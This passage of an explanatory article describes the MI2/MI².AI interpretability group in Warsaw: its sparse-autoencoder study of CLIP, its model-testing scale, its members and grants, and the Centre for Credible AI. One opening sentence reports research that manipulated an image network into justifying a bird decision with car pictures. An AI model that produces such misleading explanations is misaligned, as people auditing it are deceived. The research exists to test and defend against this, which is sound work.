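They differ more over images, where three rules are not enough. Rudin thinks interpretable designs are possible there too, including networks that base their decisions on similar cases. Baniecki and Biecek tested networks of this type in *Birds look like cars* (2025) and got one to use pictures of cars to justify its decision about a bird. Such networks evidently need testing as well, but the result does not apply to short lists of rules.

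### Looking inside CLIP

The group has also begun to study the internals of large general-purpose models, whereas DALEX never uses a model's internals. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) examines CLIP, a model that turns an image or a caption into a list of numbers (768 in one version). An image and a matching caption get similar lists, so CLIP is useful for image search and as a part of other systems. The numbers are hard to interpret because CLIP spreads each concept over many of them.

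A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list x as a much longer list z, here with 6,144 entries, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c),  x̂ = W₂z + b.

The autoencoder learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b and c, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When few entries are active, each is more likely to represent one recognisable thing, such as a smile. A common way to keep most entries at zero is to penalise large values, but this also makes the remaining entries too small. Another method, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries, but it uses the same k for every image, even though a crowded street takes more concepts to describe than a plain wall.

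Zaigrajew and colleagues apply TopK repeatedly to the same image, with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and train the autoencoder on the sum of the errors:

L(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖²,

where x̂ᵢ is the list rebuilt from the kᵢ largest entries and αᵢ is a weight. Since the attempt with one or two entries also counts, the autoencoder has to put the coarse content of the image there and leave the details to later entries. The sets of entries fit inside one another, hence the name Matryoshka, after the Russian dolls. The results below are for ImageNet photographs. The last column is how often a classifier puts the rebuilt list in the same category as the original.

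| Autoencoder | Entries at zero | Variance lost | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (λ = 0.003) | 64.9% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% | 93.0% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on small k | 82.9% | 0.7% | 98.7% |

With equal weights, Matryoshka beats this penalty version on every measure. TopK with k = 256 leaves more entries at zero than Matryoshka but loses slightly more of the variance.

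Rudin's worry about second models applies to the autoencoder, since it is a second model, but the table at least shows how large its errors are. The names of the entries are a weaker point. The team matched entries to words by comparing them with CLIP's own lists for those words. For the sparser Matryoshka version, 140 names passed the team's checks, which covers about 2% of the entries, while an average image activates about 1,050.

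The named entries can already help with an audit. The team trained a classifier on CLIP's lists to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, then strengthened one concept at a time to see how the answer changed. "Bearded" pushed it towards male and "blonde" towards female. "Glasses" also pushed it somewhat towards male, a shortcut a developer would want to know about. Two other teams had independently proposed the Matryoshka design in December 2024, so the group's contribution is mainly the evaluation and the work on CLIP.

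### Model Science

In *Model Science*, from August 2025, Biecek and Samek proposed a discipline for all this work. A data scientist typically starts with one dataset and fits many models to it. A model scientist would start with one finished model and use many datasets to study it. They divide the field into verification, explanation, control (correcting how a model behaves) and interface (how people explore it). The paper is a programme and a review of the literature, with no experiments of its own. Its most practical part is a scale for how severely somebody has tested a model:

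| Level | Data for the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The training data |
| 2 | Separate data that resemble the training data |
| 3 | Data from another period, place or device |
| 4 | Cases chosen to make the model fail, without knowledge of its structure |
| 5 | Cases chosen to make the model fail, with full access to it |

Ten of the 12 published COVID-19 studies had not tested their models on another database, so they probably stopped at level 2. Audit teams in banks already use level 3 for credit scoring, according to Biecek and Samek. The scale covers only the choice of data, and the tester still has to decide whether to measure accuracy, fairness or something else.

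### From MI2 DataLab to MI².AI

The group changed its name from MI2 Data Lab to MI2.AI between late 2021 and 2024, apparently without an announcement. A Warsaw University of Technology catalogue from about 2021 lists the group under the old name, but already puts responsible machine learning first among its subjects. The university also called Biecek the head of MI2DataLab in its article on the start of xLungs. By 2024 the university's news described him as the leader of MI2.AI, and he gave MI2.AI as his affiliation in the position paper with Samek.

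The two names overlapped for a while. A recruitment page for HOMER and xLungs places both projects at MI2DataLab but directs applicants to the website with the new name. The group has not explained the change, but dropping "DataLab" suits a group that now mostly studies models. Its mission, according to *MI²Research*, is to "responsibly build machine learning predictive models". CZIiTT's leaflet on xLungs, *Godna zaufania sztuczna inteligencja w radiomice*, calls the group just "MI2".

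## Members, alumni and funding, up to the Centre for Credible AI

### Who has belonged to the group

Students did most of the group's work. In July 2026, the page *The Team* listed 21 members, 21 collaborators and 29 alumni. Sixteen of the members were students, half of them doctoral students. Of the alumni, 16 had only a bachelor's degree and two had doctorates. If these are the degrees they held when they left, many joined as undergraduates and did not stay long.

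The collaborators are more varied, and include the political scientist Bartosz Pieliński, the physicist Julian Sienkiewicz, the information designer Hanna Piotrowska and Mariusz Adamek, a professor of medicine who works on lung cancer screening. Some projects needed this range. DARLING (2022–2024), which aimed to trace how ideas about regulating AI spread between scientific, expert and legal texts, required computer scientists, political scientists and physicists, according to its plan in *Research grants*.

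The team page is out of date. It still lists Katarzyna Woźnica, Weronika Hryniewska-Guzik and Katarzyna Kobylińska as doctoral students, but according to Biecek's own website all three completed their doctorates in 2025. Krzysztof Kotlarz, who finished in the same year, is not on the page. Some of the first members are also missing from the alumni list, including Piotr Smuda, Agnieszka Sitko and Aleksandra Grudziąż, who wrote early packages for the group. The total of 71 people is therefore too low.

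### How students joined

In his 2022 CV, Biecek wrote that he preferred to teach through projects and tried to involve students in research. At MiNI he had taught "research workshops" since 2017 and, since 2018, a course in which teams build a data analysis system. At MIM he had run a master's seminar in machine learning since 2019. He also helped to shape MiNI's data science degree, as a member of its programme committee from 2018 and chair of its final examinations from 2020. The degree became the group's main source of recruits. Sixteen of the 40 people with a biography on the team page studied it.

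Students also joined through theses, as with factorMerger, and through paid jobs. The 2016 call offered posts to master's students, and undergraduates later worked as research software engineers. One of them was Jakub Wiśniewski, a third-year student and president of the university's student data science club, who developed the group's tools for detecting bias.

HOMER's grant paid for two postdoctoral researchers. It came from SONATA BIS, a National Science Centre scheme for setting up new research teams. ARES and DeMeTeR have grants from PRELUDIUM BIS, which supports doctoral students' research.

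### Some of the people

Hubert Baniecki co-wrote the Python version of DALEX as an undergraduate at the Warsaw University of Technology, where he earned a bachelor's degree in data science in 2021 and a master's in 2022. He then began a doctorate at the University of Warsaw, where he studies attacks on explanations and ways to evaluate them. In October 2026 he won the Witold Lipski Prize, one of the most prestigious awards in Polish computer science, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Badacze sztucznej inteligencji laureatami 22. edycji Nagrody im. Witolda Lipskiego* (2026). The jury awarded two equal main prizes of 25,000 złoty, and the other went to Michał Nauman for work on reinforcement learning.

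The same article describes Baniecki as a researcher at the Centre for Credible AI, which Biecek now directs, and mentions his research stays at Meta in New York and at LMU Munich. He is now using game theory, the source of Shapley values, to explain models that combine several kinds of data. Baniecki was still a doctoral student when he won the prize, and Biecek's website listed 2026 as the expected year of his doctoral defence.

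Alicja Gosiewska and Marcin Kosiński joined earlier. Gosiewska moved from the genetics software to iBreakDown and the critique of additive explanations. Kosiński co-wrote the archivist paper with Biecek. The team page lists both as alumni with master's degrees.

The earliest doctorate on Biecek's list is Tomasz Stanisławek's 2021 thesis on extracting information from documents rich in graphics. Barbara Rychalska followed in 2023 with a thesis on an interpretable recommender system (software that suggests items to users) for very large datasets. Both worked mainly on language processing and are now among the group's collaborators.

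Four people finished in 2025. Woźnica's thesis was *Towards Trustworthy Automated Data Science*. Her main interest is automating the choice of hyperparameters, the settings a modeller fixes before training. Hryniewska-Guzik, the first author of the COVID-19 checklist, wrote about deep learning models for medical images and about explanations designed for people. Kobylińska worked on explaining models of tabular data, with examples from medicine. Kotlarz worked on deep learning for livestock genomes, a subject close to the questions about eggs and milk that first drew Biecek to research.

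Mustafa Cavus is an assistant professor at Eskişehir Technical University in Turkey. He joined MI².AI in 2021 as a postdoc and worked on HOMER. He studies imbalanced data, in which one outcome is much rarer than the other, and "glocal" explanations, which fall between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model.

Biecek's most recent award is the Maciej W. Grabski distinction, worth 20,000 złoty, which FNP gave him on 16 November 2026 for his work with the public, promoting sound ways of analysing and presenting data and debunking myths about AI. In the announcement, Baran mentions that Biecek brought useR! 2026, the international conference of R users, to Poland. Biecek also runs Epic Fails, a poll that uses well-known AI blunders to draw attention to real risks. Baran says over 10,000 people took his online course. The figure in his CV was 7,000 for the two courses in 2022,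 but more people may have taken part since. FNP had also given Biecek its START scholarship for young researchers in 2010, and Baniecki has since won the same scholarship.

### Who paid for the research

The table lists the group's main grants. The details come from *Research grants*, except for DeCoviD's, which come from Biecek's CV. Neither source gives the amounts.

| Project | Years | Funder | Scheme | Number |
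|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLGenSig | 2017–2021 | National Science Centre | OPUS | 2016/21/B/ST6/02176 |
| DALEX | 2018–2022 | National Science Centre | OPUS | 2017/27/B/ST6/01307 |
| HOMER | 2020–2025 | National Science Centre | SONATA BIS | 2019/34/E/ST6/00052 |
| DeCoviD | 2020–2022 | Warsaw University of Technology | IDUB | – |
| xLungs | 2021–2024 | National Centre for Research and Development | INFOSTRATEG | INFOSTRATEG-I/0022/2021-00 |
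| ARES | 2022–2026 | National Science Centre | PRELUDIUM BIS | 2021/43/O/ST6/00347 |
| PINEAPPLE | 2023–2025 | European Space Agency | – | AO/1-11524/22/I-DT |
| PvSTATEM | 2023–2027 | European Union | Horizon Europe | HORIZON-WIDERA-2022-ACCESS-07-01 |
| PINEBERRY | 2024–2025 | European Space Agency | – | 4000144194/23/D/BL |
| DeMeTeR | 2024–2028 | National Science Centre | PRELUDIUM BIS | 2023/50/O/ST6/00301 |

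The numbers for PINEAPPLE and PvSTATEM look like references to calls for proposals rather than to contracts.

Biecek's CV from April 2022 differs from the table in several places. It lists MLGenSig under SONATA BIS and starts HOMER in 2019. It ends MLGenSig, DALEX and HOMER a year earlier, possibly because it gives the planned dates. It ends xLungs later, in 2025, which fits better with the project's evaluation for a third phase that year. Its number for xLungs has "002" instead of "0022", so the number is probably missing a digit.

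The National Science Centre paid mainly for new methods. Its newest grant, DeMeTeR, funds research on the internal representations of diffusion models, which generate images, and on ways to change these representations to make the models safer and easier to explain.

Most of the money for applications came from other funders. In PINEAPPLE, a project for the European Space Agency, the group worked on explaining models that estimate soil properties and detect methane in hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. PvSTATEM is a trial in Ethiopia and Madagascar of a new way to control *Plasmodium vivax* malaria, in which a blood test for antibodies to the parasite determines who gets treatment. The Warsaw group's task is to develop models and digital tools so that the trial's data can also help countries monitor the disease.

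According to Biecek's CV, DeCoviD was for explainable diagnosis of COVID-19 from lung CT scans. The university paid for it through its research excellence programme (IDUB).

### Companies and Solutions42.ai

The group's clearest company partner is KP Labs, which has its own satellite, Intuition-1. They worked together on PINEBERRY, a project on AI models that help run space missions. The plan included a catalogue of security and explainability problems to guide people who validate such models. Two master's students, Agata Kaczmarek and Dawid Płudowski, worked on the project.

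Biecek has also worked for companies independently. His website lists research and development for Samsung, Netezza, IBM, Disney, iQor, PositiveSolutions and LekSeek over 15 years. LekSeek is also named in a publicly funded project at the University of Warsaw from 2018 to 2020. Wojciech Jaworski led the grant, and Biecek coordinated one task.

In 2021 Biecek founded a company, Solutions42.ai, to offer this experience to other firms. It provides training, develops software, builds models and validates existing ones. The work is similar to the group's, but the business is separate, and its client fees are not part of the group's funding. The company does not appear in the group's list of grants or on its team page.

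### The Centre for Credible AI

All the group's grants were for particular projects and ran out after a few years. In 2025 Biecek obtained money for a research unit with its own posts and premises. The money came from International Research Agendas, a programme in which FNP distributes European Union funds to build centres of excellence in Poland. According to Warsaw University of Technology's *PLN 30 million for the Centre for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at WUT*, FNP chose three projects in that call and gave them a total of nearly 90 million złoty. Biecek said that FNP also wanted a well-developed commercialisation plan, and that this was difficult to reconcile with the scientific aims.

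The Centre's share is 29,971,105 złoty for 2025–2029, under contract FENG.02.01-IP.05-0058/24. This is just under the maximum of 30 million that one project can normally receive, and the Centre states in *Centre for Credible Artificial Intelligence* that all of it comes from EU funds. Most of the money is for staff and for putting the technology into use. By the end of the project, the Centre is supposed to have produced tools and standards for auditing AI models, and an observatory that monitors widely used AI systems. After that, it hopes to support itself through work with industry and other research institutions.

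The Centre began work on 1 June 2025 as a university-wide unit and opened officially on 7 October. Its strategic partner is the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, and Biecek's co-author Samek, who works there, spoke at the opening. Warsaw University of Technology's *Official inauguration of the WUT Centre for Credible Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the Centre also held its first international workshop that week, mainly to strengthen its cooperation with the institute. In the Foundation for Polish Science's *Centre for Credible AI* (2025), Biecek said he wanted the Centre to become "the European benchmark for explainable, credible and transparent artificial intelligence" within five years.

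### Teams without leaders

The plan was for about 20 researchers in four teams. The university named a leader for each team when it announced the grant, but a year after the Centre started work, only Biecek's position was settled. The last column of the table shows the situation in May 2026, according to the Centre for Credible AI's *Our Team*. The university uses the names in brackets in its job notices.

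| Team | Subject | Leader in the original plan | Leader in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED-XAI | Testing, exploring and controlling models | Przemysław Biecek | Przemysław Biecek |
| BLUE-XAI (XAI4Human) | People's trust in AI and its effects on society | Katarzyna Budzyńska | To be announced |
| BIO-XAI (BioXAI) | Genomics and molecular modelling | Dariusz Plewczyński | To be announced |
| PHYS-XAI (ComplexSystems4AI) | Whether models respect physical laws | Janusz Hołyst | To be announced |

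Budzyńska, Plewczyński and Hołyst were not among the Centre's researchers in May 2026 either. Biecek knew Hołyst from RENOIR, an EU project on how information spreads. Hołyst led the project at the university, and it had paid for Biecek's visits to California and Singapore in 2018.

The university instead advertised for new leaders, for XAI4Human and BioXAI in October 2025 and for ComplexSystems4AI in January 2026. In the January call, Politechnika Warszawska's *Informacja o konkursie* (2026), the university offered 255,000 to 320,000 złoty a year before tax and promised a decision by 31 May. Five people applied to lead BioXAI, and the Centre chose Damian Wójtowicz, according to Politechnika Warszawska's *Rozstrzygnięcie konkursu na stanowisko adiunkta*. Months later, the Centre's website still listed no one in that post. Under the terms of the university's calls, winning a competition does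 not guarantee employment, so either Wójtowicz had not taken up the job or the Centre was slow to update the page.

In October 2025, the university advertised one associate professor post in each of the three teams, XAI4Human, BioXAI and ComplexSystems4AI. According to the results, each post had one candidate and the committee appointed nobody.

The university had more success hiring assistant professors. In April 2026 it chose Kamil Książek from four candidates, and in May it chose Agata Wijata and Maciej Szymkowski from seven. Wijata's background is close to the group's space projects. She had been a visiting researcher at the European Space Agency and had co-written AI algorithms for KP Labs' satellite, according to Politechnika Warszawska's *Rozstrzygnięcie konkursu na stanowisko adiunkta / Assistant Professor* (2026). In August the university advertised two more assistant professorships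 for people with experience in space applications, with a decision due by 30 September.

Pay is much better than it was in the group's early days. In 2016 a doctoral student on MLGenSig received about 3,000 złoty a month. In the autumn of 2025, the Centre for Credible AI offered researchers without a doctorate 120,000 to 160,000 złoty a year for full-time work, or 10,000 to 13,300 a month before tax. According to the advertisement, the median full professor in Poland earns about 12,000. The 2016 payment was a scholarship rather than a salary, and prices have risen a good deal since then, but the difference is still large.

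Students can still join early. The Centre for Credible AI has advertised half-time posts for doctoral students, two of them in research software engineering. Its *RICA Fellowships* (2026) also offered students of any year a two-month research project with a mentor and a stipend of about 5,000 złoty. One project tests AI systems that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In another, the student trains an AI agent to play a game called Ortho at the Copernicus Science Centre.

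### What remains of MI².AI

Seven of the group's 21 listed members now work at the Centre: Biecek, Baniecki, Vladimir Zaigrajew, Bartek Sobieski, Bartosz Kochański, Płudowski and Kaczmarek. Two collaborators also work there: Julian Sienkiewicz as a researcher and Piotrowska in administration. Woźnica, Hryniewska-Guzik and Kobylińska, who recently earned doctorates, were not on the Centre's staff list in May 2026. Most of the Centre's other researchers do not appear on the group's page, though some may have joined the group since it last updated the list.

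The Centre belongs to the Warsaw University of Technology, though the group took its name from faculties at two universities. The connection with the University of Warsaw continues through people such as Baniecki and Sobieski, who are doctoral students there. The Centre described them as its own researchers on its news page when they presented their work at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

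Sources differ on which name they use for Biecek's work. In December 2025, his website described him as the leader of MI2.AI and did not mention the Centre. FNP's announcement eleven months later called him the Centre's director and did not mention MI².AI. But the group has not closed. Its list of grants shows PvSTATEM running until 2027 and DeMeTeR until 2028.
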